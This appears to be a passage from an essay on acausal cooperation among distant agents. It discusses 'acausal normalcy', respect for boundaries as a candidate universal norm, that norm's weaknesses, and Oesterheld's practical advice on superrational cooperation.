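Perhaps distant agents should not look for individual partners. Predicting a particular stranger takes a lot of effort, and the result applies only to that stranger. Rose could instead ask which rules almost any reflective agent would want others to follow, and follow them herself. Others who asked the same question might reach similar answers. On this view, sometimes called *acausal normalcy*, people have long done something like this in moral philosophy.

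Respect for boundaries is one candidate for such a norm. Cells, bodies, homes and countries all have boundaries, and most beings that have one would presumably like others to ask before crossing it. A civilisation that followed the norm would not enter another's territory without consent, and would not need to know what else the inhabitants valued.

This avoids some of the difficulties of ECL. Rose no longer needs to estimate how many agents hold each set of values or divide her resources between them. Leaving others alone often requires little of her, so she loses less if she is wrong about who is out there.

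The norm of respecting boundaries still depends on distant agents reaching the same answer. A mind without clear edges, or one that copies itself freely into others, might not regard boundaries as important. The norm seems obvious to humans partly because they have bodies and homes, so its appeal on Earth is limited evidence of its appeal elsewhere. Even agents who recognised the norm might break it for gain, as people often do with norms they accept.

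Oesterheld's similarly modest practical advice is to encourage ordinary cooperation, openness to a range of moral views and reflection on what matters. He also hopes that our descendants, who may understand distant agents better, will take up superrational cooperation. Someone who doubted every premise about distant agents could still reasonably accept most of this, because ordinary cooperation and moral reflection also benefit people who can meet.
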